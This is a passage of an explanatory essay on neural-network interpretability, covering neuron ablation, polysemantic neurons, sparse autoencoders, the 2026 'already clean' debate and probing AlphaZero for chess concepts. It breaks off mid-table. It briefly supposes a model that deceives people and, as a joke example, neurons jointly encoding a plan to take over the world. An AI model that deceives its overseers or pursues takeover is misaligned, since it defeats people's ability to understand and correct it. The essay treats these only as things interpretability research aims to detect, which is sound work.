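Morcos and colleagues also found this pattern in networks trained on correct labels. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and the five that did best on new images survived more deletion than the five that did worst. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, resistance to deletion correlated with accuracy on new images (0.914). They argue that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to hit something the network needs. This fits the modular-addition network, where memorised answers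 required larger weights than the rotation procedure did.

### Training networks to have fewer selective units

Deleting a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network had to develop such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) investigated this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by changing the training. They added the average selectivity of all units, with an adjustable weight, to the error that training minimises, to push selectivity down or up.

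Reducing selectivity did surprisingly little harm. In a network trained on a small version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% when average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the normal network. A CIFAR-10 network lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of twenty, almost to zero. Even small increases in selectivity reduced accuracy, and at the strongest setting the small-ImageNet network's accuracy fell to around 25%.

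Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the selectivity had shifted into combinations of units, as in the rotated AlexNet, by searching for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum fell too, so much of the selectivity was gone. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it stayed about the same. This makes sense because the network has to sort information by class before it can output a separate score for each one.

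*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring for understanding networks. The experiments support the narrower claim that a network can classify images well without many class-selective units. An ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has, just as one network can compute exclusive-or by counting its inputs even though another does so without counting.

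### How both results can be true

Much of the conflict comes from averaging accuracy across classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the deletions and looked at each class separately. When they removed one unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points, which is too little to notice.

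Other units also had large effects on single classes. When Zhou and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer one at a time, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50. They also confirmed the earlier finding that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much its removal lowers overall accuracy, although it is a good predictor of the drop in the worst-hit class.

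Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though. The digit and CIFAR-10 networks have only ten classes, so a 23-point loss in one class would lower the average by 2.3 points, which would be easy to notice. Zhou and colleagues didn't test those networks.

The two camps probably also disagree partly because they measured different things. Morcos and colleagues measured preference for a *class* and said they had not looked at other features. Curves appear in photographs of almost everything, so a curve detector would presumably get a low selectivity score and be counted among the confusing units, even though it is one of the best-understood units. A snow detector would presumably score low too, because snow helps to identify many kinds of scene. In VGG-16, units that mattered to many classes matched named concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none. If this explanation is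 right, the damage from deleting unselective units in early layers is not evidence that the important units are unintelligible.

Redundancy explains more of this, since backup units can hide the effect of an ablation. If two units both detect snow, removing one may change nothing, and only removing both would show that the network relies on snow. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Amjad and colleagues in which single deletions suggested that selective units were unimportant, but deleting many together suggested that they helped. Redundancy would also explain why the networks that generalise well withstand ablation, since a network with spare copies can lose many units before it fails.

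The ability to recognise a ski resort therefore depends mostly on a small group of units in each layer, rather than on a single unit or on the whole network equally, and the groups for different classes overlap. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, reports a similar result for connections. The researchers pruned AlexNet separately for each of 1,000 classes. For half of the classes, 5% of the connections or fewer (still thousands) were enough to keep 85% of the original score on their measure.

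Researchers can explain how neurons work together in only a few parts of these networks. Olah and colleagues traced one such part through four layers of InceptionV1. Two separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads and suppress each other, then merge into units that respond to either direction. This is impressive reverse engineering, but it explains how the network finds a dog's head, which any person can do. The networks' advantage over people was largely in telling 120 kinds of dog apart, and neither the dog-head circuit nor the deletion experiments explain that advantage.

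## The cat-and-car neuron and the dispute over what a neuron means

Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, named for its layer and number, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made it famous in 2020 as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several things that people would consider unrelated. This was a practical problem for them because they explained circuits by naming units and then interpreting the weights between them. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later unit could mean that the later unit detects cats, cars or both.

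They suspected that the network was saving space. A photograph can contain far more kinds of things than a layer has units, and according to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents them by giving features overlapping directions in activation space. Much of the field spent the following years building tools to separate those directions. In October 2026, one of the people who had proposed the hypothesis wrote that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

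### Three features in two units

A layer with two units can carry three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose only A is present, with strength 1, so the layer's activation vector is (1, 0). The next layer reads each feature by multiplying this vector by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products. For arrows of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, leaving (1, 0, 0), the correct strengths of A, B and C.

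If A and B are both present, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1), and ReLU turns them into (0.5, 0.5, 0). The correct answer is (1, 1, 0), so both features come out at half strength. If all three features are present, their arrows cancel, and the result is the same as for an empty input.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others. The network could instead give A and B a unit each and ignore C, which produces a squared error of 1 whenever C is present, or p on average. Packing in all three produces a squared error of 0.5 when exactly two are present and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

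| How often each feature is present | Average error, C ignored | Average error, all three packed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0165 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5625 |

A network that ignores a feature makes an error every time the feature appears. If it packs features together instead, it makes an error only when two appear at once, which almost never happens when features are rare. When each feature appears 1% of the time, packing produces about a 66th of the error that ignoring does. The advantage disappears at around 46%.

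Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and a space with that many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Any two features therefore interfere only slightly, but the interference adds up, so only a few features can be active at a time.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

Both units in this example are polysemantic. The first is positive for A and negative for B and C, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. But finding polysemantic units does not prove superposition, because polysemanticity is something researchers observe in units and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes between the two.

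Two features in two units can produce the same observation without packing. If the features point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), they are at right angles and don't interfere. Each unit still responds to both, but only because the features lie diagonally to the units. Bau and colleagues created this situation deliberately when they rotated AlexNet's activation space.

A neuron may also seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the concept that connects the things it responds to. A reader of the same post imagined a unit whose activation rises when a gas gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. Both increase entropy, but someone who had never heard of entropy would call the unit polysemantic.

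### Looking for the features with a second network

If superposition is the cause, the features exist as directions and the task is to find them. In the two-unit example with rare features, activation vectors recorded over many inputs would lie almost entirely along three arrows, and anyone who plotted them could see A, B and C. With thousands of dimensions nobody can plot them, so researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to do the job. For each activation vector x it computes

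f = ReLU(W·x + b)

x̂ = f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fm·dm + c

The directions d1 to dm are the dictionary, and m is usually many times the number of units. The numbers f1 to fm say how much of each dictionary entry goes into the copy, x̂. Training adjusts W, b, c and the dictionary to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fm)

while the original network stays as it is. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second charges for every entry used, so nearly all of the f values end up at zero, and λ sets how much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter list. (The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the charge by making the arrows longer and the f values smaller.) The result for one input is a short list of entries with a strength for each. The entries come without names. Researchers have to look at the inputs that activate an entry most and work out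 what they have in common, just as they do with units.

In InceptionV1, the method found the curve detectors, mentioned above, that are not single units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes polysemantic neurons as the roadblock in the original attempt to reverse-engineer the network.

Most of the work since then has been on language models. Even small ones are better than people at predicting the next token of a text, the only task in their basic training. This doesn't make them better writers, but it is a narrow skill that nobody programmed in, and their units must somehow produce it.

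Researchers at Anthropic began in 2023 with a tiny model that had a single layer of 512 units. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The sparse autoencoder replaced such units with entries whose meanings looked much clearer, including one that seemed to stand for "God".

### Trouble with the dictionaries

According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, closer inspection showed that a feature like the "God" entry might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different maps.

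A larger dictionary tends to split one entry into several narrower ones, so the number of features found depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Training the autoencoder again from another random start also changes some of the entries, even though the network under study hasn't changed. These differences are a problem for the claim that a dictionary lists the network's own parts.

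Sparse autoencoders also get similar scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights, which have no learned features to find. One possible explanation is that text already contains many rare, separate elements, and random layers largely preserve them. Some of the features found in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but researchers often can't identify which ones from the usual summary scores.

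The most common of those scores is the share of the variation in activations that the copy reproduces, often 90% or more. But a far cruder method also scores fairly well. In *stefanhex s shortform*, stefanhex sorted activation vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster, which accounted for 72–87% of the variation. At a glance, each cluster also seemed to have one meaning. The last 10%, which the autoencoder misses, could easily contain things the network needs.

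Networks represent some things as circles or curves rather than as a list of directions. The modular-addition network places its numbers on a circle, and a dictionary would tend to split that circle into separate entries, such as "around 3" and "around 20", with nothing to show that they form a ring. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* demonstrates the problem with a model of a car on a hill, in which the activations for the car's positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line from one position to another, they crossed regions where the model's output made no sense. In some cases the line hit a different part of the curve, and the car jumped to that position.

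By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards whatever helps with specific safety problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

### A V-shape

Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped write the 2020 description of 4e:55. On 15 October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and his colleagues had misread their evidence.

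Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the grid of images that excite neuron 4e:55. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he describes opening it again and, for the first time, spending a few seconds considering what one thing the images might all show. He saw a V almost at once. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

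The value of the V-shape explanation depends on whether it predicts what else excites the unit, beyond the original pictures, and it does so quite well. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the unit fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds pool-table corners, which nobody would have guessed from "cats and cars", and the pointed fronts of bullet trains.

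Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. He counts more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose or outline common to cars, dogs and other objects.

Besides 4e:55, the evidence for superposition in that network had included one circuit, in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread over several dog units in the next. The 2020 team took this to mean that the dog units stored the car feature for a later layer to use. Cammarata now says that nothing downstream reads that combination back out, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This weakens the old account more than the V does, because a feature counts as stored only if a later unit uses it.

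It doesn't settle the matter for the whole network, though. He blames much of the mess in InceptionV1 on an architecture that made the later layers overflow. But sparse autoencoders found curve detectors spread over several units in the early layers, which a problem in the later layers can't explain. These detectors might be diagonal to the units, like the two features in the example above, with no packing involved.

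### How a neuron could acquire several meanings

Cammarata proposes an alternative he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones as training goes on. His simplest example is a language-model unit that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone might well call the finished unit polysemantic if they hadn't watched it develop.

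In another language model he found a unit that mostly fired on "pr" but also on some apparently random strings and some Bengali. The strings were encoded web addresses that contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr", so the unit did not seem to be the arbitrary mixture he thought he had finally found.

Both theories predict units that respond to things that look different, but they differ on which things share a unit. Under superposition, the best features to pack into the same space are ones that rarely occur together, such as cats and car fronts, because collisions reduce accuracy. Under recursive generalisation, a unit's meanings should be related and should appear one after another during training.

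They also disagree about small networks. If networks use superposition because they have too few units, smaller networks should mix more unrelated things in each unit. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes, with later improvements to the architecture, and found that the small ones had coarser units instead. One unit covered many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate units for specific cars. In an improved network with the same size and training data as the original, he judged 99–100% of the units in the last layer to be easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. These are his own judgements of networks he trained, but he has put the improved one online for anyone to browse.

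Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structures in one language model carry over to models with other architectures and training. This gives some support to the idea that the groupings aren't arbitrary. If each network packed unrelated things wherever they happened to fit, there would be no reason to expect two networks to pack them alike. However, Gong and colleagues describe the shared associations as not fully intelligible, which is far from "clean".

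### Counting the neurons with one job

The numbers in the essay got the most attention and need the most careful interpretation. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used a language model to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable. The same year, raters at Anthropic scored units of the small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median unit got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

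| Model | Sample or unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | About 1.7% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 randomly chosen neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

The new figure for GPT-2 XL comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

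A "pole" is one end of a neuron's range. In GPT-2 XL, a neuron's activation is mostly zero or positive, much as with ReLU. Newer language models such as Qwen3-32B compute two weighted sums of the same inputs, put one of them (the gate) through a smoothed version of ReLU, and multiply the result by the other. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two poles may have different jobs. The audit counts the poles separately, so a neuron with one job at each end counts as two clean poles, whereas it would previously have been counted as one neuron with two meanings.

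thezvi objects that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement, and he is right. The model changed, the thing being counted changed, and so did the question. The 2023 project tested how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the new audits ask whether a neuron or pole has one main job. A neuron can pass the second test and fail the first if its job is hard to put into a sentence. The two GPT-2 XL figures are the fairest comparison, because at least the model is the same. A sample of 500 puts the 70% within about 4 points either way, so luck can't explain the gap, but the change in the question could explain a good deal of it.

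Cammarata says that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations, and that he included them because early readers felt lost without a number. One Qwen neuron fires strongly on the *Titanic* and weakly on other sea voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. He would call this one meaning, or one meaning with offshoots. His tool had listed "unrelated jobs" for this neuron that turned out to be places where the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only the text before the neuron fired.

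### Whether understanding compounds

Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each answer makes the neighbouring ones easier. Once researchers know what feeds into a neuron and where its output goes, only a few explanations of that neuron remain possible. He thinks larger models should help too, because their neurons are more specialised and so easier to recognise. He concludes that explaining an entire network may be easier than explaining only the part of interest, such as whatever makes a model deceive people. He expects AI agents to do much of the work.

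Cammarata's position on parts and wholes is unusual. He wants to explain the network from single units, but thinks the explanation of each unit depends on those of the others. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on his work, quotes a passage in which he says he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them as control flow, where what matters about a neuron is what it lets through and keeps out.

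The crossword comparison both supports and weakens the argument, since a wrong answer makes its neighbours harder to solve, and a vague description of a neuron hardly constrains the descriptions of its neighbours. The argument therefore depends heavily on how precise the descriptions are. Cammarata calls the strongest version, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

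### The companion paper

The technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its neurons are divided into groups, called "experts", and only a few groups run for each token.

For each input, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero. This raised the model's loss, its error at predicting the next token, by 2.9%. That is good evidence for concentrating on strong activations, which Cammarata's audit had done with much less justification. It also weakens the objection about the *Titanic* neuron, since removing most weak activations causes a fairly small rise in loss.

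Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes", meaning distinct jobs. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested whether it was useful to someone who hadn't seen the activations. Given only the description, a language model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because the description "mentions of Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responds to ski towns. Two other tests were harder. In one, an agent could use the description to write text that activated the neuron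 more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the other, the researchers removed a neuron's strong activations and substituted values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

### What counts as one meaning

IBTimes UK reports that Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

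*NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break the description of a neuron into small conditions and then sorts these into clusters of meaning. It found about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the apparent contradiction between this count and "one main job" may come from how finely meanings are divided. For example, "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" could be counted as one job with two offshoots or as three clusters.

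One possible solution is to interpret a neuron by what it does to the output instead of by what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. In a transformer, every neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap worked out which words that vector makes more likely. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely both when the text refers to the author of the fourth Gospel and when it refers to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is about as polysemantic as a neuron can be, and an automatic description of those inputs didn't mention John, but its effect on the output is simple.

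They found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The output is arguably what matters for predicting the next word. But a researcher who sees this neuron fire still has to look at other neurons to tell whether the text is about scripture or hacking.

### Combinations of neurons

Nanda's other objection is that describing every neuron would still not give a complete picture. His deliberately silly example in Hindustan Times is a neuron for pointed objects that might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Nobody could detect the plan from the descriptions "pointed" and "socks", even though both are correct. The exclusive-or network showed the same problem with two units.

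Defenders of neurons reply that combinations of readable parts can also be readable. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so facts are spread across neurons. But the neurons involved mostly stood for concepts related to the fact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits directly through neurons. One of the main reasons researchers had used dictionaries was that they expected circuits made of neurons to be hopelessly large.

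A single prediction may still involve many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining a prediction therefore means accounting for many more neurons in a larger model, even though the model looks cleaner as a percentage. The study is small and pseudonymous and drew little notice, but its method is simple and easy to check.

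Descriptions of neurons already have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

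None of these results explains why language models beat people at guessing the next word. The modular-addition network kept its accuracy when short formulas replaced most of its units. A comparable test for a language model would replace most of its neurons at once with values guessed from their written descriptions, then check whether it still predicts text better than a person. Tigges and colleagues recovered 73% when repairing the loss of a single neuron, but small errors in thousands of descriptions could add up and leave the model unable to predict anything useful.

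## How AlphaZero learned chess and what grandmasters learned from it

AlphaZero, which also plays Go and shogi (Japanese chess), learned chess from the rules and by playing against itself, without using any human games. Image classifiers and language models learn from photographs and text that people made, so finding human categories inside them is not very surprising. AlphaZero is therefore a better test of whether a superhuman network's knowledge resembles ours, and of whether people can learn the parts that don't.

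### Learning by self-play

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a position and produces two outputs, which are useless before training. The policy, p, is a probability for each legal move, and the value, v, is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The tree search is ordinary code that people wrote. It explores possible continuations from the current position, one simulation at a time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how the search picks moves to explore. It favours moves with a high probability from the policy, a high average value in earlier simulations, and few visits so far. Each candidate move's share of the visits then gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the policy's probabilities, p,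 because the search has looked ahead.

Suppose the policy gives three moves, A, B and C, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search runs 800 simulations. The search starts by exploring mostly A, but the positions after A keep getting low values, so it explores B more. The final visit counts might be 200, 560 and 40, which makes π 25%, 70% and 5%. AlphaZero picks a move according to π for each side in turn until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.

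Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − (π1·log p1 + … + πn·log pn) + c·(sum of the squared weights)

The first term penalises a wrong value. If v was 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.64. The second term penalises a policy that differs from the search's choices. In the example it is 1.09, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the policy matched π. The last term keeps the weights small, much like the weight decay in the modular-addition network.

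The improved network then guides the next searches, which start from better guesses and so produce better games and better targets for the network to imitate. The only outside information in this loop is the rules of chess, which define what moves are legal and who has won.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 more to train the network. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, which scored positions using human-designed features. The fully trained AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish at one minute per move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none.

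### How much of the strength is in the network

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second in that match and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's network must have been much better at telling which positions were worth examining. But AlphaZero still examined up to 4.8 million positions per move, far more than any person could consider.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how well the network plays without search. They ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. A program can play from the policy alone by picking the most probable move. To play from the value alone, it has to score the position after each legal move, which amounts to looking one move ahead.

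| Version | AlphaZero's Elo rating | Leela Chess Zero's Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1777 | 2292 |
| Value only | 1992 | 2418 |
| Network with 400 search simulations | 2470 | 2858 |

Even 400 search simulations, a tiny fraction of what AlphaZero used against Stockfish, make it 693 Elo points stronger than its policy alone. At that gap, AlphaZero with search should score about 98% against its policy alone.

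These ratings come from games between programs, so they don't translate directly into human ratings. The best available comparison is a 270-million-parameter transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues. It was rated 2299 in the tournament and 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which they call grandmaster level. AlphaZero's policy was more than 500 points weaker than this transformer, so it was very probably not superhuman. Leela's raw network was about as strong as the transformer or somewhat stronger, which suggests that it plays fast chess at grandmaster level but is not clearly better than the best people.

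The player that no human can beat is therefore the network and the search together, so explaining every unit in AlphaZero's network would not explain its superhuman play. The search is fairly easy to explain, though, because it is a short program that its writers understand. A full account of one move might need to list millions of evaluations, but the part of each that is hard to understand would still be the network's output.

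Training can also shift work from the search to the network. AlphaZero's network is continually trained to predict the results of its search. Ruoss and colleagues took this further by training their transformer on 15 billion evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching. The transformer learned to approximate those evaluations without searching, though it remained much weaker than Stockfish.

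### Looking for human concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the network without the search. They trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved copies along the way. The main body of the network has 20 blocks of layers, each producing 16,384 activations.

The researchers took positions from human games and had a program label each one for many concepts. Some labels came from the functions that Stockfish 8 used to score things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116 functions for concepts such as whether a player has both bishops or a pawn is pinned to the king. For every concept, layer and saved copy of the network, they trained a separate linear probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on new ones. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no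 better than guessing.

The study had good controls. Probes on the raw board showed what was readable before the network had computed anything, and probes on the untrained network showed what was readable with random weights. Probes trained to predict random labels scored zero everywhere. These controls were needed because some concepts, such as a simple count of each side's pieces, were readable from the raw board, so a high score for them is not evidence of what the network has learned.

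Many other concepts scored low on the raw board and in the untrained network. Their scores stayed low until about step 32,000 and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically climbed over the first ten layers and then levelled off. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, a fairly complicated quantity, scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. The score for whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move kept rising all the way through the network, which suggests a little look-ahead. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were barely readable at any point.

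*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer version of the paper, reports that accurate probes needed only a small fraction of the units in a layer, so many concepts can be read from a combination of relatively few units. The probes were trained with a penalty for using many units, so the units they left out may also carry the information. The penalty may also have made some concepts look less readable than they were. If separate units mark a threatened queen on each square of the board, a probe limited to a few units will keep those for the most likely squares and miss threats on the rest.

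### The order of learning

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value output from the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights in their formula settled close to the piece values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. When they used broader concepts, material (the value of the pieces on the board) and space began to matter by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility became important only around step 32,000.

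Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, found a similar order by reading games between the saved copies before he had seen the other results. The copy from step 16,000 lost all 100 games to the one from step 32,000, which he attributed to the earlier copy's crude evaluation of material. By step 64,000 the main improvement was in king safety. By step 128,000 the network was much better at judging which attacks would succeed.

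AlphaZero's choice of first moves narrowed as it trained, while human players' choices widened over the centuries. The untrained policy spread its probability almost evenly over the 20 legal first moves. After a million steps, it was about as spread out as an even choice among seven. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, human players nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, their choices were about as varied as an even choice among three or four. The comparison is a little unfair, since the human records are mostly of good players and AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

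Separate training runs also ended up preferring different opening moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, and experts now consider them equally good. Two of AlphaZero's training runs put 86% and 89% of the probability on one reply, and two others put 89% and 93% on the other. Yet when the researchers repeated the probing on a second run, the concepts had developed in much the same way. An account of what AlphaZero represents may therefore apply to a retrained copy better than an account of which moves it prefers.

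### Why readable does not mean used

Probes show only correlations. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe for "the queen can be captured" may instead detect something that usually accompanies a capturable queen. The usual remedy is to intervene, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. If a queen is shielding its king, for example, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, which changes two concepts at once. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position produces, in which case its output means little.

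The researchers examined the probes' worst errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 of these cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, typically in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore an unfinished exchange because its search continues until the captures are over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to take the coming capture into account. The information a network needs to represent therefore depends partly on the search it is paired with.

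McGrath and colleagues also split AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without human labels. They could interpret some, but most of those in later layers remain unexplained.

### Finding concepts that people lack

Searching AlphaZero for a list of human concepts can't reveal what it has learned that people don't know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead collected positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. What the stronger version had learned late in training was likely to matter in those positions.

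For each position they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it rejected. They recorded the network's activations at each step of the chosen line (z⁺) and of a rejected one (z⁻), and looked for a vector v that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

while keeping the sum of the absolute values of v's entries as small as possible. This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a merely decent one. (An all-zero vector would satisfy the condition as written, so a usable version also has to demand some minimum gap.)

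For example, if a layer has two units and the minimum gap is 1, the chosen line's activations might differ from the rejected line's by (1, 2) at the first step and (−1, 2) at the second. The smallest solution is then v = (0, 0.5). The first unit drops out because it is higher in the chosen line at one step and lower at the other, while the second unit is higher at both. In the real network, v picks out a combination of units that distinguishes the plan AlphaZero prefers from its alternatives.

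Schut and colleagues first tried their method on human concepts, using positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a longer version of the paper, they also shifted the network's activations towards the vector for a theme. AlphaZero's policy then solved more of the puzzles on that theme, so these vectors influence which move it chooses. The vectors that best separated the theme's positions from others helped most.

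### Two filters

Most of the vectors were useless because they fitted only one position or stood for something familiar. The researchers first filtered out concepts that a weaker network could not learn. They used an early copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some example positions, and tested it on others.

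A student trained on a concept's positions improved considerably more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In fifty passes through a small set of examples, the student trained on the concept learned what would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Using this test as a filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between grandmasters. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and those for the human positions spanned 7,857, although the raw human positions were very slightly more varied. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set always gave the better match, which removed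 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. A vector counts as "novel" if it fits the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games, so some player may already know the idea.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts over three rounds, with four puzzles per concept in each round. In the first round, they looked for the best move. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

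| Grandmaster (anonymous in the results) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
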